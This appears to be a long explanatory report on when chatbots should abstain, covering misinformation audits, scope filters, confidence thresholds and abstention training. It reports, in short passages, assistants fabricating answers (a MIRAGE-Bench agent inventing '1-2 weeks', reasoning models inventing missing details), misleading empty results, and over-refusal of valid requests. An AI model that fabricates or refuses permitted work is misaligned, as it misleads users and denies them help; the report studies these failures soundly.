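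NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots gave no answer to 31% of prompts in August 2024 and to 0% in August 2025, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes the change to the addition of web search. Instead of citing the end date of their training data, the chatbots now answered from whatever they found, including sites that propagandists had set up for chatbots to draw on.

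NewsGuard counts a non-response as a failure, however, and by that measure the chatbots improved. Its press release puts the combined failure rate at 49% in 2024 and 35% in 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025), so the chatbots debunked the claim 51% of the time in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Which year was better depends on how much worse a false answer is than none. If a debunk earns one point, a non-response earns nothing, and a false claim loses *c* points, the 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18*c* per hundred replies and the 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35*c*. These scores are equal when *c* is about 0.82, so the 2024 chatbots were better if a false claim does at least as much harm as a debunk does good.

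Two months are weak evidence for a trend, though. Talbot and Olson (2025) reported the June 2025 round for NewsGuard in *AI False Claims Monitor*, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers July.

| NewsGuard round | Repeated the false claim | No response | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

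The rate of false claims rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. NewsGuard suggests that July's rate was low because there was less breaking news, which gave fact-checks time to appear. In June, six of 11 chatbots repeated a story that a Chinese military cargo plane had flown to Iran. Established newspapers had run it too. Each round tests so few claims that one such story shifts the overall rate. The fall in non-responses is steadier and easier to believe.

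NewsGuard's design is a good test of whether chatbots resist falsehoods, but an imprecise test of whether they hide gaps in their knowledge. A third of the prompts imitate someone who wants to spread the false claim. NewsGuard reasonably defends these prompts as realistic in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. But a chatbot that declines to write propaganda is following a policy, so its refusal doesn't show whether it would have admitted ignorance to an honest questioner.

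The 2026 rounds show the same difficulty more clearly. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated just over 28% of false claims in January. In July, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) left malicious prompts out of its main comparison and tested only claims favourable to China. The chatbots repeated 24% of them in English and 33% in Mandarin. In August, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. Most of that gap came from Chinese chatbots that declined to discuss subjects sensitive to Beijing. The failure rate counts a chatbot that repeats a falsehood the same as one that declines to answer because of censorship, and neither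 tells a user that evidence is missing.

An October 2025 study by the EBU and the BBC used ordinary questions from audiences. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, and some of their own, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists assessed 2,709 replies to the shared questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Faulty sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and 20% of replies had significant inaccuracies. The assistants refused to answer 17 of all 3,113 questions, or 0.5%.

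Some of those replies answered questions about a period after the assistant's knowledge ended, without saying so. In late May, weeks after the election of Leo XIV, three of the assistants named Francis as the current Pope. Copilot did so in a reply that also gave the date of Francis's death. The assistants had web search and could have looked up the answer.

The EBU contrasts the 0.5% with a refusal rate of 3% in an earlier round, but only the BBC took part in that round. In the BBC's own results, refusals fell from 13 in the first round, which had 362 assessed replies, to one in the second, which had 237. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that in 2024 Gemini often declined to answer questions about the British general election. Much of the decline in refusals may therefore come from Google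 relaxing a policy on news and politics, rather than from assistants becoming less willing to admit ignorance. This is an inference, because the EBU study did not sort refusals by cause.

As refusals disappeared, the share of the BBC's replies with significant problems also fell, from 51% to 37%, which does not fit well with the idea that answering more means misinforming more. Nobody marked in advance which questions lacked a settled answer, so there is no proper total to compare the 17 refusals with. The study does show that assistants almost never declined to answer, and that a fifth of the replies had serious factual errors.

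### Limits of place and language

Even a careful reader can easily miss a geographic gap in an assistant's coverage, because the answer is correct somewhere. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published its first chatbot benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the replies on accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But several gave rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them.

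The other recurring weakness was that chatbots presented stale information as current. Asking the same questions daily is a good way to catch this, along with answers that change for no reason, which a single round would miss. But daily repetition doesn't make up for having only 22 questions. Even if a chatbot handled all 22 without fault, its true error rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 13%.

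In a separate trial of claims circulating online, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave the correct answer days later, often with a link to Full Fact's article on the claim. Coverage had changed because someone had since written about the claim, so audit results should be dated.

Language hides gaps in much the same way. Every model in the Stanford test did worst on Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79% compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary of that research, describes a question about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, but the model found an English-language trade site that put it at 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. The error didn't come from the model's command of Hindi, and the reply gave a Hindi speaker no hint that the evidence came from an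 English-language site. Testers can find such cases with little effort by asking the same question twice and changing only the nation or the language.

### Chatbots against search engines

A chatbot that hides gaps may still leave people better informed than a search engine would. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, asking a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, according to the results published at the end of August.

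In comparing chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if nothing in its reply challenged the narrative or its sources, and a search engine failed if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports 12 failures in 180 chatbot replies (7%) and 18 in 120 pages of search results (15%). The rule was lenient on search engines, since a page could pass with one sound link among several bad ones, and the reader still had to pick it out. However, 15 narratives is a small sample, and Google objected that the questions were rare.

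The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, which is a kind of abstention, but most of the summaries it did show failed to debunk the narrative. Abstaining often doesn't help if the system still answers the questions it gets wrong. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

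This is evidence against the more pessimistic reading of the other audits. Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. But NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 narratives, so the test used only falsehoods that someone had been able to refute. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others on narratives with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of those that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. They did worse where less had been written, which is also where users most need to be told that coverage is limited.

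The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial to measure what people learn from chatbots. Some participants researched political questions by talking to a chatbot and others by searching the web. Political knowledge rose by the same amount in both groups. This is the most direct evidence available on whether chat makes voters more ignorant than search does, and it is reassuring. But knowledge can rise on average even if some people become certain of something the chatbot had no basis for. To find them, a trial would have to include questions with no good answer and then ask participants which of their new beliefs they had reason to doubt.

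## Setting the scope and recognising requests outside it

The council's testers could write an unanswerable twin for each question only because they knew what the website contained. For the assistant to recognise such a question from a resident, someone has to write down its scope, meaning the requests its operator has decided it should serve. Scope can differ from coverage. The model behind the council's assistant can probably write a decent Python program, but the council may not want to offer that service.

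### Writing a scope that people can test

A scope such as "The assistant answers questions about council services" is hard to test, because two testers could disagree about whether it includes advice on a parking appeal. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote more detailed scopes for 21 test assistants in *OffTopicEval*, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each scope gives the assistant's role, the requests it should handle, the requests it must refuse, a fallback reply and some examples. A council could list each excluded kind of request next to a similar one that the assistant should handle, and add where to send people who make the excluded request.

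| Outside the scope | Close to it, but inside | Route for the excluded request |
|---|---|---|
| Which day is bin day in the next village? | I'm moving here from the next village. Which day is bin day? | The neighbouring council's website |
| How much council tax do I owe? | How do I check what I owe? | The resident's online account |
| Will I win my parking appeal? | How do I appeal against a parking fine? | An independent advice service |
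| Write me a cover letter | Which jobs is the council advertising? | None; the reply lists what the assistant covers |

The middle column settles cases that a list of topics would leave open. To check it, the council can ask several people to label a batch of requests as in or out of scope, then rewrite the scope wherever they disagree. Lei and colleagues had three people label their in-scope questions and replaced any that did not get three in-scope labels. It is hard to tell which requests fall outside a scope. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) gave paid workers tasks meant to produce out-of-scope requests, but only about 69% of the results were out of scope.

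An answer can be correct and still be out of scope. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, even a sound reply may breach regulations, so testers should deliberately include such requests in their tests.

Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, studied an assistant for merchants at the e-commerce company Shopify. One merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The tool had no filters for gender or age, but the assistant searched the customer labels for those words and reported that it had found nobody. The merchant could reasonably have concluded that the shop had no such customers. Xie and colleagues trained the tool's model to return one of four reasons when it can't proceed, each with its own next step. If the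 request is ambiguous, the assistant asks what the merchant means. If a detail is missing, it asks for it. If the request belongs to another tool, the assistant passes it on. If no tool can do the job, as with the age filter, the assistant says so and suggests filters that exist.

### Sorting requests into known intents

Older assistants use a classifier to match each request to an intent, which is one of a fixed list of purposes such as "check balance" or "report lost card". Developers train the classifier on example requests labelled by intent. For a new request, it computes a raw score for every intent and converts the scores into probabilities. These add up to 1 even when none of the intents fits, so developers add a second score to decide whether to reject the request.

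The simplest is the highest class probability. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, accept the likeliest intent *c* only if

p(*c* | request) > δ

and otherwise treat the request as out of scope. They choose the cut-off δ, a number between 0 and 1, by trying values on practice requests.

The energy score uses the raw scores *z* before the conversion:

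energy = −log(e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂ + … + e^*z*ₖ)

High energy means that no intent received a strong raw score, so the system rejects the request. With three intents, raw scores of 10, 7 and 7 give the first intent a probability of 91%, and so do scores of 3, 0 and 0. The energies are about −10.1 and −3.1, so an energy cut-off can separate two requests that have the same probabilities.

A third method rejects a request if its meaning is too far from that of every known example. To measure this distance, software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Some newer assistants compare the request with their documents instead. The railway assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) rejects a request if its average similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3. An operator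 can't simply copy that threshold, because similarity scores depend on the embedding model and the documents.

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 to test such methods. Its 22,500 in-scope requests cover 150 intents in ten areas, including banking, travel and cooking. Another 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", fit none of these intents. BERT, then a leading language model for classification, identified the intent of at least 96% of in-scope requests with either an extra "out of scope" category or a probability cut-off. But it recognised only 40% of out-of-scope requests with the extra category and 52% with the cut-off. More out-of-scope training examples helped, but the best result from any system was 66%. A developer who measured only in-scope accuracy would have missed how often the assistant failed to recognise requests outside its scope.

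CLINC150 is still in use. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) tests on it together with Banking77, which has 77 closely related banking intents, and a collection of programming questions. But most of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are easy for a narrow assistant to recognise. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them and found that only four were related to banking.

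One study made a harder test by removing five of CLINC150's 15 banking intents, chosen for their similarity to the remaining ten, and treating requests for those five as out of scope. With ten training examples per intent, a RoBERTa classifier caught 96% of unrelated requests but only 86% of the similar ones. Tuning the cut-off for the similar requests also lowered its accuracy on in-scope requests from 89% to 77%.

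Out-of-scope requests are harder to recognise when they resemble supported ones. Training teaches a classifier to tell its known intents apart, and a request for an unknown but related service may share the features it learned. For example, "When is my bill due?" looks much like "How much is my bill?" Shared words may contribute to the confusion, but they don't fully explain it. Zhang and colleagues hid "bill" and four other shared words in a question about when a water bill was due, and RoBERTa still classified it as a question about the amount, with 84% confidence.

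The same difficulty arises in conversations. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant tasked with getting a colleague's approval to delete some software repositories. When the colleague asked a related question that the assistant had no information about, it made up the answer "1-2 weeks".

### Language models as detectors

A language model can sort requests without training examples. The prompts in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) list the intents, define a label for everything else, and supply the preceding messages and the required output format. An operator can change the scope by editing the list of intents. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa on half of CLINC150's intents, and it scored 0% on the other half because it had no labels for them. Claude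 Haiku 4.5, a small language model, scored about 94% on each half when given the list of intents for that half.

They also compared the two on the full test, after training RoBERTa on all 150 intents and some out-of-scope examples. The third row below isn't in their paper but follows from its scores.

| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope requests given the right intent | 96.0% | 89.2% |
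| Out-of-scope requests caught | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| In-scope requests wrongly flagged | about 0.2% | about 3.5% |
| Median time per request | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |

Rodrigues and Vas conclude that the language model is far better at abstaining. It caught many more out-of-scope requests, but it also turned away more than ten times as many valid ones.

Some small models reject nearly every out-of-scope request but mishandle most valid ones. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) asked 22 open models to label each request as law, finance, healthcare or none of these. Llama 3.2 3B rejected 99.97% of the requests that fit none of the subjects, but routed only 18% of the valid ones correctly. The researchers attribute such results to trouble with the required output format rather than ignorance of the subjects. A different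 prompt raised Granite 4 Tiny's accuracy on valid requests from 37% to 91%, but its rejection of the others fell from almost 100% to 76%. The larger Gemma 3 27B scored 95% and 97% on these two measures without prompt tuning.

In both studies, the model only had to choose a label. Lei and colleagues tested the riskier arrangement, in which the model reads its scope and writes the reply itself. They asked it valid questions, unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions rewritten to look relevant.

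| Model | Accepted valid questions | Refused unrelated questions | Refused disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Newer models have replaced all five, and ordinary users have little reason to disguise an exam question. But the five differed enough that an operator who switches to a cheaper model should repeat the scope test. Prompt wording also affects the results. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each question to follow the original instructions, which raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% while barely reducing its acceptance of valid questions. The same reminder cut Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of valid questions from 74% to 37%.

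Answering one out-of-scope question can also make an assistant more likely to answer others. As a personnel assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of unrelated questions in fresh conversations, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised unrelated question.

### Screening a request before answering it

Many assistants now make a separate, small model call to check the request before another call writes an answer. The checking call doesn't have to produce a helpful reply, so it may be less prone to drift from the scope, though Lei and colleagues didn't test this.

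The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 245,000 three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules, uses this design. The scientists who submit structures sent its US branch about 19,000 messages in 2025, which a small expert staff had to answer. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that uses the archive's documentation to answer routine questions.

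Before the system searches any documents, GPT-4.1-mini labels the message as on-topic or off-topic. The scope includes greetings, submitting structures, validation reports, archive policies, data formats and the methods of structural biology. The system declines sales pitches, vendor registrations, job applications and spam. If a message is on-topic, the system retrieves up to eight passages and gives them to the model that writes the answer. That model has instructions to state when the passages are insufficient and to direct the person to a feedback form that reaches the support team.

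The screen is therefore lenient. A question about an unusual laboratory method will probably pass even if the documentation doesn't mention it, so the second check has to deal with it. This suits a help desk whose clearest off-topic messages are advertisements, since the system can reject those with little risk of rejecting a scientist's question. But Chithari and colleagues report no error rates for the screen, so its performance is unknown.

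At the University of South Carolina, Carolina Guide applies a stricter screen to questions about academic policy, refusing requests for course recommendations, guesses about how a petition will turn out, and personal data. Torkian and Zhou (2026), in *Carolina Guide*, report that the whole system refused 12 of 14 forbidden requests and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. In one failure, the assistant answered a question about the university's Aiken campus using the Columbia campus's rules. Because the test included only 15 harmless questions, the true rate of unneeded refusals could be anywhere from below 1% to about 30%.

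### Why half the refusals can be mistakes

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 5% are out of scope. Its detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the rest.

| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 500 requests outside the scope | 400 | 100 |
| 9,500 requests inside it | 380 | 9,120 |

The detector stops 780 requests, and 380 of them, or 49%, are valid. The share is this high because valid requests outnumber out-of-scope ones 19 to 1, so even a 4% error rate on valid requests stops many of them.

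Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a live service. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, they labelled 6,492 real requests to a commercial assistant. When their language model judged every request, it caught 70% of the out-of-scope ones, but only 51% of the requests it flagged were out of scope.

Published tests can hide the problem by including too many out-of-scope requests. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024), from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, describes tests of detectors on artificial requests, half of them off-topic. When GPT-4o mini flagged a request, it was right 95% of the time. If only 5% of requests were off-topic and its error rates stayed the same, it would be right about half the time.

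An operator therefore needs to use real traffic to estimate the share of out-of-scope requests before choosing a threshold. That share can vary even within one product. Xie and colleagues estimated that 24% of requests to Shopify's customer-grouping tool needed an explanation instead of an answer, compared with under 2% for its sales-analysis tool. With the error rates in the worked case, about 86% of a detector's refusals would be correct if 24% of requests were out of scope, but only 29% would be correct if 2% were.

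The threshold also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If 5% of requests are out of scope, Claude Haiku 4.5 would catch about 140 more of them per 10,000 requests than RoBERTa and turn away about 310 more valid ones, based on the figures from Rodrigues and Vas. That is worthwhile only if letting an out-of-scope request through does more than about twice as much harm as turning a valid one away. Letting a request for a diagnosis through to a pharmacy's assistant may well do that much harm. A poem written by the council's assistant does almost no harm, so the council could set a lenient threshold for unrelated tasks and a strict one for legal advice.

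An assistant can pass uncertain requests to a second model. In the system that Zaera and colleagues built, a fast classifier handles most requests and passes those with a high distance-based score to a language model. On the live service's data, this worked slightly better than sending every request to the language model, and it cost less.

An average can also hide differences in which users are turned away. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) warns that scope filters may wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others, and recommends setting the threshold on representative traffic and then monitoring it. Lei and colleagues found such a gap between languages, with Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model accepting 73% of valid questions in English but only 49% in Hindi.

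The message shown with a refusal has to suit both groups in the "stopped" column. Larson and colleagues considered false alarms the lesser problem because the fallback reply invites the person to try again or explains what the system supports. That holds only if the reply does one of these things. "I can't help with that" does neither, and it leads 380 people with valid questions to think the assistant doesn't cover their questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found a similar problem with two filters meant to stop harmful medical requests. The filters blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of harmless clinical questions, and the standard refusal gave no clinical guidance.

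A better message lists the subjects the assistant covers, offers a way to rephrase the question and directs users elsewhere for the kind of question it excludes. It shouldn't state as fact that the question is out of scope, since that will be wrong nearly half the time. When Carolina Guide rejects a question as out of scope, it searches its documents for related policies and, if it finds any, shows rephrased questions that the student can click. A student who asks which statistics course to take might get a button for the statistics requirements. Torkian and Zhou haven't yet measured whether students use these suggestions or find them helpful.

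### Assistants without a list of topics

All of this assumes that an operator can say what the assistant is for. ChatGPT and Claude are supposed to help with almost anything, so there is no list of topics to check a request against. Chua and colleagues, whose detectors compare a request with the operator's instructions, concede that being off-topic means little if those instructions amount to "chat about anything".

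An operator can't list every topic a general-purpose assistant covers, but can list other limits, such as whether it has access to the user's calendar or to web search. A screening step can compare "move my dentist appointment" with the list of connected tools as easily as a bank's assistant can compare a request with its intents. The list can also include the kinds of help the company excludes.

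Unlike limits of scope, gaps in the model's knowledge can't be listed by topic, because they depend on the particular question. The model may know Albert Einstein's birthday but not Adam Kalai's, though both questions belong to the same topic.

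## Deciding when the model knows too little to answer

To tell a question like Einstein's birthday from one like Kalai's, an assistant needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. It can then answer when the estimate passes a threshold and abstain when it doesn't, which researchers call selective prediction. A higher threshold reduces errors but also lowers the answer rate, the share of questions that the assistant answers. Chow analysed this trade-off for recognition systems in 1970, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied the mathematical foundations of selective prediction.

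### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and declining to answer scores zero. If *c* is 1, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% if *c* is 3 and 90% if *c* is 9. Most benchmarks set *c* to zero, which lowers the threshold to zero and so rewards guessing.

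In a hypothetical example, the council's assistant receives 1,000 questions and sorts them into three bands by confidence. It would get 95% right in the band of 600, 70% in the band of 250, and 30% in the band of 150.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if *c* = 1 | Score if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 790 | 210 | 0 | 580 | 160 |
| Abstain on the lowest band | 745 | 105 | 150 | 640 | 430 |
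| Abstain on the two lowest bands | 570 | 30 | 400 | 540 | 480 |

Abstaining on the lowest band halves the errors and loses only 45 right answers. When *c* is 1, this is the best of the three policies. When *c* is 3, the assistant should also abstain on the middle band, because 70% is below the 75% threshold. Abstaining on both bands becomes the better policy when the penalty exceeds about 2.3 points per wrong answer.

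As with scope filters, the harm a mistake does depends on the subject, so *c* can be lower for questions about bin days than for questions about eviction deadlines.

### Estimating confidence

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. Suppose the council's assistant overestimates *p* by 20 percentage points in the middle band, putting it at 90%. When *c* is 3, it then answers those questions and scores 430 instead of 480. An operator can correct this error by collecting a few hundred questions with known answers, sorting them by the assistant's confidence and finding the point below which it is wrong too often. That point is hard to locate precisely with a small sample. If the assistant is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, no threshold will separate them.

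The estimate that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that the model already computes as it writes. Software multiplies the probabilities of the pieces that make up the answer, and a low product suggests doubt. But the product measures how likely the wording is rather than the fact. For example, a model may put nearly all its probability on a library having closed in May but split it between "in May" and "last May", so that each looks doubtful. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, also tested stopping rules based on these probabilities and found that a threshold set on one kind of question worked poorly on another. Many commercial models don't give operators the probabilities.

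Repeated answers need no such access. The software asks the same question several times and measures how far the replies agree. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai would have failed this check at once. But replies can differ in wording and still agree, so a refinement called semantic entropy first groups them by meaning. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of replies in each group, the entropy is

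*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ)

Ten replies that all mean the same thing give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 1, and ten different meanings give about 3.3. The assistant abstains when the entropy is high. This method requires generating and comparing ten answers to deliver one, and it misses any error the model makes consistently. If a myth appears often enough in the training text, the model may repeat it in all ten replies.

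Operators can also ask the model how sure it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of this approach and reports mixed results. In one study, with a suitable prompt, larger models gave better-calibrated estimates of their confidence. Several others found that stated confidence performed poorly and didn't carry over well to new kinds of question.

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In one method, a right answer given with confidence *q* earns a reward of 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses *q*². The average reward is highest when *q* equals the true chance of being right. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this method on two small models in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. The smaller one, with 1.7 billion parameters, ended up using only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which leaves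 little choice of where to set a threshold for answering. The larger one used more of the scale, but partway through training its answers began to get worse while its calibration kept improving.

The last approach is a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, like the one Nguyen and colleagues built. Someone has to train it on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and Xie and colleagues point out that operators can't foresee all the odd ways people will ask the unanswerable ones. It is also hard to tell what a probe has reacted to, and a company that rents its model from a developer usually can't see the model's internal activity.

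### What training for reasoning does to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta built AbstentionBench to test how well models abstain without any of these mechanisms. They kept 17 of the 82 existing question collections they had shortlisted, and made three more by deleting the background from maths and science problems, leaving only the final question. The test has more than 35,000 questions and covers six reasons to abstain.

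| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How many languages did people speak 50,000 years ago? |
| The premise is false | In which year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? |
| The answer may have changed since training | Who is top of the league this week? |
| The answer depends on taste or values | Was Bach a better composer than Mozart? |
| The situation lacks a detail | The vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much does my dog need? |
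| The question itself is unclear | How far is Newport? |

Kirichenko and colleagues gave the test to 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models scored almost perfectly on one collection of questions about famous unknowns and close to zero on one of medical questions. Size made almost no difference to the average score across Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them largely on problems where software can check the result. In two of these models, abstention was on average 24% lower than in the ordinary models their developers had started from. This was surprising, because working through a problem step by step might be expected to help a model notice that a number is missing. The drop appeared even in maths, which reasoning models train on most. One of the two, s1.1, sometimes made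 up the missing information and carried on. When the researchers let it reason for longer, it answered answerable questions better but abstained no more often, and on some collections of questions it abstained less.

The reward is the likely cause. If every training problem has an answer, the model is never rewarded for declining to give one. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The earlier stages mostly improved abstention, and the final stage, which rewards checkable answers, reduced it.

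The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, both now old. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so slight differences between models mean little. The study therefore needed repeating. In 2026, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, by Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, and the result held up. The reasoning versions were consistently better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining in four of the six pairs.

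People also answered 24 of the questions. The 83 participants who passed the attention checks recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people did. They tended to write more when a question had no answer, although they had usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their working. The participants had seen examples of both kinds of question beforehand, which probably helped them, but the models were also warned in their prompt that information might be missing.

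In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AbstentionBench before and after ordinary maths training. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model abstains on most unanswerable questions and rarely on answerable ones.

| Prompt | Before maths training | After maths training |
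|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to abstain where appropriate | 70.2 | 64.7 |
| Doesn't mention abstaining | 54.2 | 60.8 |

So maths training made abstention worse with one prompt and better with the other. The disagreement with Kirichenko and colleagues may arise partly because Li and colleagues started with a raw model that had not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. In the table, asking for abstention raised the score by 16 points before maths training but by only 4 afterwards. An operator who relies on an instruction such as "say so if you don't know" should therefore test whether it still works each time the model changes.

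In many failures, doubt appears in the model's reasoning but not in its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this often. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution and then fail to abstain. Xie and colleagues compiled 102 phrases that tend to appear when a model is working on an impossible problem, most of them about missing details or things it can't determine. Their software counts these phrases as the model writes and halts it when they become too frequent. The assistant can then abstain or ask for the missing detail.

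An operator can set the limit using only answerable questions. They might collect the model's written reasoning on 99 of them, record the highest density of phrases expressing doubt in each, and sort the 99 values from lowest to highest. If the 95th value becomes the limit, the software will wrongly halt at most 5% of new answerable questions, as long as these are of the same kind as the original 99. The method requires the full text of the reasoning, which some companies hide, but no access to the model's internals.

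### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A developer can train a model on examples in which the right reply to a hard question is "I don't know". Li and colleagues warn that the model may learn the surface features of those examples and abstain only on questions that resemble them. They instead trained models on about 70,000 pairs of worked solutions, each labelled with a larger model's judgement of which solution was more trustworthy, before the ordinary maths training. At 14 billion parameters, this method beat ordinary training by 2.2 points in maths and 5.6 points in abstention, so improving abstention need not make a model worse at maths.

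A more direct method is to give points for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and "I don't know" scores *r*, somewhere in between, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above *r*. This is the threshold rule with a different zero point. Giving 0.8 for abstaining is equivalent to deducting 4 points for a wrong answer when a right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0.

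Arora and colleagues found that rewarding a model for declining to answer works badly with standard training methods. In one experiment, a small program had to find its way through a maze or stop at a safe square that was easy to reach. At first it solved only about a fifth of the mazes. When stopping earned 0.4, it soon stopped every time and never solved a maze again. When stopping earned 0.1, it no longer stopped at all. At a 20% success rate, taking the 0.4 earned more than attempting the maze, but once the program always stopped, it had no more successes to learn from. A language model trained on maths collapsed in the same way, answering "I don't know" to everything.

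Their remedy, GracefulRL, changes what the training maximises to

(1 − *r*) log P(right) + *r* log P(not wrong)

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. A model that has almost stopped trying therefore still has a strong incentive to try.

The same work lets a user set how heavily errors are penalized. Arora and colleagues trained one model at five values of *r* at once, adding a different sentence to the question for each. At zero, the sentence was an instruction to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer. At 0.8, it read "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." After training, whoever writes the prompt sets the penalty by choosing the sentence. On problems from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, a model with 4 billion parameters was wrong 79.1% of the time when it always tried. With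 the most cautious sentence, it was wrong 8.9% of the time, and the share of problems it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

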